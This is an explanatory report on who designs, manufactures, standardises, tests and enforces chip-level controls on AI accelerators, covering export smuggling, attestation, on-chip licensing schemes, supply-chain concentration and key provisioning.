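# Who builds and enforces controls on AI chips: designers, manufacturers, standards bodies and security testers

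## What chip-level controls are and which firms and bodies have a hand in them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are American company Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100. Developers connect thousands of these chips to train a large model. A chip-level control is a feature in the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages it) or its enclosure that reports on or limits where or how people use the chip. Chips on sale already contain some of the parts for such controls, but most of the controls exist only as proposals. No organisation could build and run one alone, because different firms design, manufacture, install and operate the chips, and only governments can make a control compulsory.

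Policymakers are interested in AI hardware because it is easier to control than data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, as O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. In the 2023 figures they cite, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so a rule aimed at them leaves nearly all chips unaffected.

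The most immediate use is in export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules, has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, and smuggling has followed. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of what the country had. That figure is a median, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Public allegations alone add up to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, though courts have yet to rule on most of them. Customs records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of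 server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces further routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment.

BIS looks for diverted chips with trade data, intelligence, industry tips and occasional visits to buyers abroad. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that these methods do catch smuggling rings but the system is struggling. A chip that could report roughly where it is would give investigators leads. The Chip Security Act would require some kind of location check. The House had added the Act to its yearly defence bill by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

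Governments also have rules that depend on how much computing a developer has used. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations on decimal numbers), and places extra duties on the model's developer. Regulators rely on the figure the developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to check that figure.

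A treaty would require more, since each state would want evidence about the chips in a rival's data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and four include kill-switches. Neither is much use unless a chip can first prove its identity.

### How a chip proves its identity to a distant server

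Suppose a regulator wants its server to check whether a device connected over a network is a genuine H100 with approved firmware. The chip has to send a response that no other device could produce. A serial number would not be enough, because anyone can copy it.

At the factory, a machine sets microscopic fuses in each chip to write a different secret number into the silicon. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds this number and checks firmware before it runs. When the owner switches the chip on, the root of trust checks the firmware for a mark made with Nvidia's signing key, another secret number, which Nvidia keeps. The chip carries only the matching public number, which can be used to check the mark but not to forge one. If someone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the chip does not run it.

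Now the regulator's server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip combines that number with its identity and a digital fingerprint of its firmware, signs the combination with its own secret and sends back the signed statement, called an attestation. The server, acting as verifier, checks the signature against Nvidia's record of genuine chips and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware, then accepts or rejects the attestation. The fresh random number prevents a cheat from replaying an old reply. If the server also times the reply, it can put an upper limit on the chip's distance, which location checks use.

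Each step depends on an earlier one that the verifier did not witness. If a factory worker copied the chip's secret, or a thief took Nvidia's signing key, a false attestation would look the same as a true one. Even a true attestation does not identify the chip's owner or the model it is training. The H100 already has fused keys, signed firmware and attestation, but Nvidia built them for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. Analysts at the research organisation RAND, whom Ansari quotes, warn that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A government worried about smugglers has to assume that they have physical access to the chip.

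### Monitoring, verifying and enforcing

Ansari's review gathers 20 mechanisms from the policy and engineering literature and sorts them by function. Seven monitor what computing power is doing or where it is. Six let an outsider verify a particular claim, ideally without seeing the developer's data or model. Seven enforce rules by preventing or penalising breaches. Only about half of the 20 depend on anything in or around the chip. The others include cloud billing records, identity checks on customers and the export rules themselves.

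The same circuits can serve all three functions. A counter in the H100 that reported its total operations to a regulator would be monitoring. A signed statement that a declared training run had stayed below 10²⁵ operations would verify a claim. Slowing the chip once the counter passed a licensed amount would be enforcement. RAND has described a scheme of this sort, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. The functions differ more in their politics than in their engineering, since an owner who accepts a meter may well refuse a chip that a foreign government can switch off.

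Ansari also rates each mechanism on a four-step scale of feasibility, adapted from the technology readiness levels that engineers use:

- *Currently deployable* means that a working prototype or product exists. Measuring a data centre's electricity use is an example. Large training runs draw high power for long periods, although a power meter alone cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation.
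- *Near-term* mechanisms need engineering work but no new research. Ansari puts software that locates a chip by timing its replies here.
- *Requires R&D* covers ideas that are plausible but have no working prototype, such as a tamper-resistant counter of operations on the chip. The H100 has performance counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, and firmware can reach them.
- *Speculative* mechanisms have no clear route to construction. In one, a large training run could start only after several governments had each approved it cryptographically. Nobody has settled what would happen if one of them did not answer.

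Several mechanisms have two ratings, depending on the version. Ansari based the ratings on published work, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. At least one rating already looks dated. In November, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reported that Nvidia would introduce location verification for specialist AI cloud firms outside the United States, though the company gave no start date.

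Everything on the top step of the ratings works from outside the chip, through paperwork, power meters, inspections and customs data. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most, including on-chip counters and off-switches, are on the third step. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip counters, and that it would take about four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. The delay comes from how the industry makes and replaces accelerators.

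### From design to data centre

An Nvidia accelerator begins as a circuit design, which includes the root of trust, and firmware. Nvidia has no chip factory, so it sends the finished design as a file to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a firm that manufactures chips to other firms' designs). TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon wafers to make the logic die, the piece that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that this happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished product ships. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the die quickly. The die and memory are packaged together about eight weeks before shipment. Leading accelerators use a packaging process that TSMC calls CoWoS, which places the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. A packaging and test firm, often TSMC itself, then checks that the assembled part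 works.

Some companies design their AI chips with partners. Epoch AI notes that Google develops its accelerators with Broadcom and that Amazon's chip unit has had help from Marvell and Alchip. For those chips, a government would first have to find out which company designed the security circuits and which holds the signing key.

After testing, the chip leaves the small group of firms that made it and may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its operator. Tavenner reports that each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI collected, but Nvidia counted only about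 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody outside Megaspeed could say where the other roughly 50,000 were, though the gap does not prove smuggling. To keep track of chips, firms once sent employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, a practice that Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes as expensive and open to abuse.

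A working control also needs standards bodies, security testers and governments, though they may never handle the chip. The table shows how the work is divided.

| Actor | Its job | What it needs from others | What only it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer (Nvidia, AMD) | Draws the circuits and root of trust; writes and signs the firmware | A precise requirement; factories that keep the chips' keys secret | Issue firmware that the chip will accept |
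| Foundry (TSMC) | Turns the design file into silicon | The final design; lithography machines | Make leading-edge dies in volume and count them at the source |
| Packaging and test firm | Joins die to memory and tests the result | Dies, memory, test programs and instructions for handling keys | Record each working chip before it goes on sale |
| Server maker (Supermicro, Dell) | Builds accelerators into servers and sells them | Chips with a reliable identity; clear rules on who may buy | Record which chip went into which machine, and for which buyer |
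| Operator (a cloud firm or AI developer) | Houses, powers and connects the servers | Firmware updates; assurance that the control will not leak data or halt its work | Give inspectors and network checks access to the chip |
| Standards body | Brings rival firms to agree on message formats and on what counts as proof | Technical detail from designers; a stated purpose from governments | Publish a specification that competitors will all adopt |
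| Security tester | Attacks the control and reports what breaks | Sample chips, documents and a threat model (a statement of which attackers the control should withstand) | Give a judgement independent of the firms that sell and use the chip |
| Government | Decides what to require, and of whom | Candid advice on feasibility; evidence from verifiers | Make the control compulsory and punish evasion |

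The table has no row for the verifier because verification is a role that Nvidia, BIS or an independent body could fill. Which of them fills it affects who will believe the result.

### Few firms at each stage

Manufacturing is highly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic chips, which is the relevant figure for accelerators. TSMC's share of the whole foundry market is lower, at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported by Focus Taiwan. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, expects 44% for the year under a wider definition that also counts companies making their own chips.

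TSMC essentially controls CoWoS packaging, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. High-bandwidth memory comes from three companies. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded figures). SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, but the same three firms split the market.

Demand is concentrated too. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of CoWoS packaging capacity and of high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, because phone and computer chips use the same production lines. An inspector could therefore count AI accelerators more easily at the packaging stage, where they make up nearly all of the output, than at the wafer stage, where most of the output is other chips.

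Lithography, the printing of circuits with light, is upstream of them all. Below the 7-nanometre generation of chips, older machines become too costly and error-prone, and manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. TrendForce (2025) calls the Dutch firm ASML the only supplier of EUV machines for high-volume production. China has a prototype, and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) relays a government target of working chips by 2028, with 2030 more realistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to forecast commercial Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, which gives some idea of how much China would have to reproduce. If the forecast is right, the supply chain should stay narrow for longer than the development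 times in Ansari's review, though with limited room for delay.

Chip-level controls are practical because chip design and production are concentrated in a few companies. A requirement on a few designers and one foundry would cover most new leading-edge accelerators, and the control would stay on each chip when it was resold, in a market whose many sellers are hard to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could even halt production if tracking failed, because so few plants are involved. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not whether the states and companies concerned would agree. Control over production does little about chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Firmware updates might add a control to some older chips, if their owners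 install the updates.

Because the supply chain is so narrow, a handful of firms have something close to a veto over chip-level controls. TSMC's most advanced production lines are already full, and a government that wanted to add a security step to production would have no other foundry of similar scale to use. Nvidia, as a designer, is in an even stronger position, because only it can sign firmware for its chips and outsiders depend on its engineers to learn what the chips can do. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, that the company could meet those requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip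 Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

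## Chip designers: circuits, firmware and signing keys

Nvidia has a near-veto over controls on its chips because only Nvidia can place the root of trust in the circuit, write and sign the firmware, certify each chip's identity, publish the values that a verifier needs to check a chip's report, and revoke keys or firmware it no longer trusts. Other designers have the same power over their own chips. Congress could require accelerators to count their operations, and TSMC could manufacture the extra circuits, but a regulator would have little reason to believe the count until the designer had done these jobs.

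### What only the designer can do

Nvidia has published only an outline of how the H100's security features work. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, filled in many details by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents.

Researchers found that the root of trust in Nvidia's chips spans several small processors, which sit beside the circuits that do the arithmetic and start in a fixed order. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, from code in read-only memory, and checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. SEC2 comes next and exchanges data securely with the rest of the server. Some boards also carry a chip from the American company Microchip that checks the Foundation Security Processor's firmware from outside. Nvidia has to finalize the on-chip part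 of the root of trust before it sends the design to TSMC, because nobody can change the circuits or the read-only memory afterwards.

Firmware is easier to change than circuits. The GPU System Processor's firmware comes with Nvidia's driver, the software that lets a server's operating system use the GPU. At start-up, the driver places the firmware in ordinary memory and passes its location to the Foundation Security Processor. That processor copies the first part of the firmware, checks Nvidia's signature and lets it run. The first part then loads and checks the second. Nvidia could probably use a driver update to send owners of existing H100s new code that reports a count of operations.

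Certificates let anyone check a chip's key. When a factory burns a secret identity key into a new H100, Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates: one for the chip's report-signing key, one for the chip itself, and three more that lead through the provisioning authority and the chip's model to Nvidia. The verifier keeps its own copy of Nvidia's certificate because a hacked driver could supply a false one. The H100 computes its report-signing key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key.

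A genuine chip can still run the wrong firmware, so the H100's report contains 64 records, each with the digital fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a setting. Nvidia publishes the approved fingerprints, called reference values, in signed files. The wiki of the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists, for example, one file for version 535.104.05 of the H100's driver and others for GPU firmware, network cards and switches. An outsider could record the fingerprints of a new release but would have trouble telling what the release does without Nvidia's source code.

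Nvidia can also withdraw its approval. Its *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the status of a chip's identity certificate. A similar check covers the files of reference values, and Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the possible results as good, revoked and unknown. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the driver or firmware can't be used after a revocation, and the user must switch to another.

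"Usable" here means only that a driver passes attestation. A revoked driver fails, but the owner can turn off the confidential features and keep computing. A bank renting the GPU would withhold its data after a failed check, but a smuggler has no reason to run the check. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module that would stop the chip unless its firmware was current, so owners would have to install Nvidia's repairs.

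A stolen firmware-signing key would do far more damage than one chip's stolen identity. Revoking an H100's certificate affects only that chip, but a thief with Nvidia's firmware key could sign altered firmware for every chip that carries the matching public key, and no update can replace a public key in read-only memory. Designers therefore have to prepare for theft before manufacture. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends three precautions for the keys that authorise a chip to run: separate keys for separate batches of chips, storage in hardware security modules (hardened devices that use a key without revealing it), and a requirement that several independent parties cooperate to sign anything. The same precautions would suit firmware keys.

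### What current accelerators have

Nvidia built these features for confidential computing, which hides a customer's code and data from the company that owns the server. Each generation covers more of the system. The H100 encrypts traffic between one GPU and the server's main processor (CPU). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Nvidia says the current Vera Rubin NVL72 extends confidential computing to a full rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Ansari, relying on a 2024 source, still treated the restriction to one GPU as the central limitation.

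A frontier training run spans many racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,400 racks, and a verifier would have to combine the evidence from all of them. An Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June covered a smaller version of this problem, which is how to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's attestation also does not extend to consumer cards, although O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in large numbers and connected them to train AI.

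CNAS includes AMD among the firms whose chips have many of the features that a control would need. It also says Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. These general statements do not show whether AMD's Instinct accelerators or Google's TPUs match the H100 feature for feature, which a regulator would need to know before writing one rule for all three.

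Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing also does not guarantee availability, because whoever controls the server can cut the GPU off at any time. This limitation matters more to regulators than to cloud customers, since a customer who loses service can go elsewhere, but a chip's owner can avoid a location check by unplugging the network cable. Several proposals would therefore make a chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

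### Firmware update, next chip or new architecture

How soon a control could arrive depends mostly on how much of the chip the designer has to change.

| What the designer must change | Examples | Chips already sold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware only | Location checks by timing; a basic operating licence; reports from existing counters | Covered, if owners install the update | Owners may keep the old firmware |
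| The next chip | A module that blocks outdated firmware; protected counters; tamper-evident parts | Not covered | The designer must commit space and engineers years ahead |
| The architecture | Thousands of licence checks spread through the arithmetic circuits | Not covered | No working prototype |

A proposal for conditional export controls, published on the policy site rebuilding.tech, similarly argues that designers could add location checks with little delay because advanced chips already have the necessary functions, while other controls may need years of research. It recommends that BIS stagger its deadlines to match.

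Firmware could enforce an operating licence that limits how much work a chip does. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the licence is a small file, signed by its issuer, that names one chip and includes a serial number and a permitted amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the owner cannot change, and rejects the file if it names a different chip or its serial number is out of date. A meter then counts down the permitted work. When none is left, the chip slows or stops until a new licence arrives. The scheme needs secure memory that survives a loss of power, or an owner could restart the chip and reuse an old licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

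Old firmware also carries a valid Nvidia signature, so a smuggler can keep using it and avoid the licence unless the chip can refuse earlier versions. CNAS accepts that the first versions of this approach would be weak. It suggests loading them onto chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion, as an extra precaution, and then making later chips tamper-evident and eventually tamper-proof.

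Some controls have become easier to implement since they were proposed. O'Gara and colleagues suggested limiting the size of a cluster by controlling the keys that decrypt traffic between its chips, which they expected to require encryption hardware on the NVLink ports. Blackwell chips encrypt NVLink traffic, so a limit on cluster size may now depend more on firmware and on who hands out the keys. Owners could still try to pass data between GPUs through the CPU, though training would probably run more slowly.

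### Metering with existing counters

A licence for a set amount of work requires a way to measure that work. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities that a chip could count. Floating-point operations track the matrix multiplication that dominates training. Heavy NVLink traffic suggests that many GPUs are working on one job. Traffic to the CPU rises when a developer loads data or saves a copy of the model. Clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip, show only that it is running. But Petrie argued earlier that they are easy to track, harder to tamper with than other measures and a reasonable proxy for operations.

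The H100 already counts many of these things. Ansari, citing RAND, lists floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on both kinds of link. Nvidia could add logic that compares a counter with the maximum in a licence and slows the chip at the limit. This is the cheapest way to build a meter because most of the circuits already exist. It is also the easiest to defeat, since firmware can reach the counters. Ansari would use it for domestic regulation, where data-centre operators are likely to cooperate.

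Even accurate counters would not be enough for a regulator, because legal thresholds apply to the computation used to train a model and each counter records only one chip's operations. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes at least 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, which is nearly 12 days for 10,000 H100s at full speed, or more than 300 years for one. The regulator would have to collect signed counts from all 10,000 chips, know that they had worked on the same model, and be confident that the developer had left none out. A developer could also split the run between data centres. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues want evidence of how a cluster is connected as well as counts from its chips.

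### Petrie's licensing blocks

Petrie assumes that the owner is trying hard to cheat. The main adversary in the design is a secret project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. One counter or one licence check would give such a project a single target. Petrie would instead spread thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each with its own licence check and each in charge of some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as an addition or the routing of data. Every block goes through the same cycle:

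1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the operation it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends this, probably through its owner, to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key that it keeps elsewhere.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance.
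5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

A chip stops working when its licences run out, so the design needs no shutdown signal, which might not reach a smuggled chip in a shielded building with no internet connection. Stealing the contents of a block gains an attacker nothing, since the block holds only a public key. Old licences do not help either, because a licence must match a new random number. If a million chips, with 10,000 blocks each, took two licences a day for five years, they would use about 3.7 × 10¹³ of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, so the chance that a new number matched an old one would be about one in 10²⁵. An attacker would instead have to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the arithmetic circuits next to them.

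Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, in case someone finds a flaw in one. The simplest kind uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper could have learned half the bits, but would still have to guess around 25 to forge the next licence. That takes up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt a second.

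The cost in silicon is small. Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, and compact versions of this circuit need about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that comes to 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100 with 80 billion transistors:

- 10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

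Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuits to hide their power use from eavesdroppers and to detect attempts to disrupt them with voltage spikes, and Petrie's blocks would need similar protection. Even if that protection made each block four times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2% of the chip's transistors.

The 0.5% figure leaves out most of the expense. Engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout without slowing the chip, and Petrie acknowledges this could complicate the physical design. Engineers would also have to show that every useful path through the chip passes several blocks, because programmers would otherwise find a path that avoids them. All of this would need testing before manufacture.

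Running the system could also create problems for data centre operators and the authoriser. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences. At 16 bytes a block, that covers about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would require 160 kilobytes. Either amount may worry an operator who keeps a data centre offline to protect its models, since someone could hide stolen data among the random numbers. The authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, if every block needed two licences a day.

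False alarms may matter most to buyers. If a fault in the blocks wrongly stopped each chip once in ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 stoppages a day. As Petrie points out, designers already manage comparable risks with the many other ready-made circuits they put into chips, but those circuits do something the buyer wants.

### How long it would take

The 18 months to four years that Ansari applies to on-chip counters is CNAS's estimate of how long leading firms would need to harden the security of AI chips, particularly against physical tampering. CNAS assumed that the firms would commit serious engineering effort and could build on features their chips already had. Petrie's blocks depend less on existing features, so the lower end of the range looks optimistic for them. In an older announcement, I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive*,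 a programme manager at the Pentagon's research agency said that a modern chip took six to nine months to design and a secure version twice as long.

The new chips would take about four more years to spread, bringing the total to five and a half to eight years. If a designer started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Allowing four years for replacement may be too cautious if the industry keeps growing. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued, and every new chip carried the control from a certain date, older chips would supply at most a quarter of the total after 20 months and less than 4% after four years. But every 10 months of delay in introducing the control would double the computing power without it. Even 4% of a much larger total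 could be enough for a dangerous project if someone gathered the old chips in one place.

Retrofitting existing chips could shorten the wait. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test one version of a guarantee processor that would sit beside an existing chip. Installing it would then require the cooperation of the chips' owners. Scher and Thiergart also warn that most of the verification methods they studied need years of research first.

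### Why designers may not deliver

The designer pays for a control that mainly benefits others. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) argues that Nvidia, AMD and Intel are best placed to do the research because they have the engineers and the underlying technology. O'Gara and colleagues expect the extra research, testing and hardware to add only a modest percentage to a chip's already high price. But customers ask for confidential computing, not for a meter. Nvidia has extended confidential computing from one GPU to a rack of 72, while the tamper-resistant counter still has no prototype.

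CNAS proposes rewarding designers with market access. If a company built specified security features into its chips, the Commerce Department would promise, for example, to approve sales to lower-risk customers in China or not to extend export controls to new countries. BIS hinted at such a bargain in October 2023, when it asked for hardware ideas that might earn an exemption from its rules. The arrangement would cost the government no money, and Nvidia has a lot of revenue to regain. But the company would have to spend for years before it got the benefit, and a later administration could change the export rules in the meantime.

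Chip designers' commercial interests partly overlap with the aims of chip controls. AI developers want better protection against the theft of their models, and according to CNAS much of the research would serve both purposes. O’Gara and colleagues add that Nvidia could use a control to enforce its own terms of service, which forbid some uses of its gaming chips. These are reasons for a designer to build stronger roots of trust and better attestation, but they give it little reason to build an off-switch for a regulator.

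Designers also need clear instructions. If a law only demands "secure" metering, Nvidia won't know whether to count operations or clock cycles, how often a licence should expire, or whether the chip must withstand a careless reseller or a government laboratory. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to study likely attackers in each export market and turn the results into a list of features. Without such a list, a company could comply with a firmware counter that a determined owner would soon defeat.

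Outsiders would have trouble telling the difference, because so much of the design is secret. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of the H100's processors produces the attestation report, since Nvidia named the Foundation Security Processor in a talk but SEC2 in its patents. They also read through the 16 megabytes of addresses by which a server can reach the GPU's control registers, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential computing switched on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, as one would expect from a working barrier. But 1,042 returned some other value, and Nvidia has not published what those registers do. They may be harmless, but a foreign government that had to rely on the chip could not tell from outside. Petrie proposes letting auditors examine the final design, then take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips. This would require Nvidia to disclose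 things it now keeps from its customers.

Control of the keys is also a problem because Nvidia currently supplies nearly every part of the proof. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes how its cloud service receives a chip's evidence, fetches the reference values from another Nvidia service and returns a signed verdict. Customers who use Intel's attestation service still depend on Nvidia's service to check the GPU against Nvidia's values. Customers can also run the comparison themselves with Nvidia's software, but they still need its certificates and reference files. A theft or long outage at Nvidia, or a secret order from the US government, could therefore affect every verifier at once. Nvidia also states that it collects the internet address and unique identity of GPUs that use the service, which is useful for finding smuggled chips but a concern for customers who want to keep a data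 centre's size private.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a way to identify a GPU without a key from Nvidia, using small differences in memory timing between chips. A verifier could use this as a second check on a chip's identity, but licences and firmware updates would still need the designer's signature.

A control on Nvidia's chips would not cover other companies' chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia has established rivals such as AMD and Google, and that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have chip projects. If only Nvidia had to include a meter, some buyers would switch to a chip without one, and Nvidia would have good reason to complain. CNAS therefore wants the US standards agency, NIST, to write technical standards and example designs that the whole industry could adopt. Companies would not each have to invent a method, but every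 designer would still have to fit the control into its own circuits, write its own firmware and protect its own keys.

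## Foundries, packaging and test firms: making the chip and giving it an identity

When Nvidia sends a finished design to TSMC, the root of trust exists only as shapes in a file. Manufacturers have to reproduce those shapes in silicon and then give each chip its own secret. They can also supply evidence that a designer can't, including an independent count of the chips they made and a check on the company that ordered them.

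### From design file to tested chip

The design file describes the shapes on each layer of the chip. TSMC adjusts the shapes so they print accurately and fills empty areas with dummy structures. A mask shop then copies each layer's pattern onto a plate called a mask. A leading-edge chip needs dozens of masks, and TSMC makes most of its masks itself.

TSMC uses the masks to print the layers one after another onto wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. About 60 dies of the H100's size fit on one wafer. Whoever has the masks can print more wafers than the customer ordered, which engineers call overproduction. The extra dies would be identical to the others.

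At wafer test, a machine touches each die with fine needles, runs the designer's test program and records which dies work. Test circuits let the machine load and read values deep inside the chip. This access would expose the chip's secrets if it stayed open, so the designer has the test firm close it permanently before the chip ships. A packaging firm joins the working dies to their memory, and a final test checks the complete part at full speed. Firms often give the chip its identity at final test, though they can do some of this at wafer test.

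| Step | Who holds the chip | What they could see or copy | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-making | Foundry or specialist mask shop | The full layout | A shape on a mask, and so every chip printed from it |
| Wafer production | Foundry | The full layout; the number of wafers | The silicon's electrical properties; the number of wafers |
| Wafer test | Foundry or test firm | The test program; values inside the chip | The results, for example by recording a good die as scrap |
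| Packaging | Foundry or packaging firm | The number of dies and memory stacks | Which parts go into the package, and where the package goes |
| Final test | Packaging or test firm | Serial numbers and public keys; secrets, if they come from outside the chip | Which keys the designer registers; whether test access stays open |

A good die that a worker records as scrap and then sells is as bad for Nvidia as an overproduced one. The defence against both is to compare counts of wafers started, good dies, scrap and finished packages.

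Surplus dies would have no certificate from Nvidia and would fail attestation. As with smuggled chips, failing attestation would not matter to a buyer who wants only the computing power, unless the chip refused to run without a licence issued to a registered identity.

### Provisioning: how the secret gets into the chip

Provisioning means giving each chip its own identity and keys. Fuses usually hold the chip's secret, with each fuse storing one bit. A fuse is a tiny link that an electric current can permanently change. An intact fuse could still be blown later, so designers add a lock that blocks further writing.

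The secret can come from the chip itself. A typical sequence has five steps:

1. The test machine puts the new chip into a provisioning mode.
2. A circuit in the chip generates a random number, and the chip burns it into fuses that only the root of trust can read.
3. The root of trust computes the matching public key and sends it out with the chip's serial number.
4. A hardware security module on the test line signs this message to confirm where it came from, and passes it to the designer.
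5. The designer issues a certificate for the public key and files it under the serial number. The test machine then blows a last fuse, which ends the provisioning mode.

Nobody outside the chip ever has the secret, but there are two ways to cheat. First, someone could tamper with the random-number circuit so that it produced only about four billion different secrets, few enough for an attacker to try them all on an ordinary computer. Second, a new chip has no identity yet at step 4, so it has trouble proving that it is a chip. A dishonest worker could create a pair of keys on a laptop, submit the public one and get a certificate for an accelerator that does not exist. Software on the laptop could then send attestations that the verifier would accept. The designer can limit this by setting a quota in the security module and comparing the number of certificates with the number of packaged chips.

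Alternatively, a security module can generate the secret and send it to the chip, which burns it into its fuses. This saves time on the test line, where every second costs money, and it lets the designer prepare certificates in advance and use a random-number source it has already tested. But the secret has existed outside the chip, and anyone who kept a copy can impersonate the chip for as long as its certificate is valid. SIM cards have the same weakness. Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, The Intercept reported in 2015 that British and American spies had hacked the card maker Gemalto to collect keys being sent to phone companies. Gemalto accepted that it had probably been attacked but denied that the spies had stolen keys on a massive scale.

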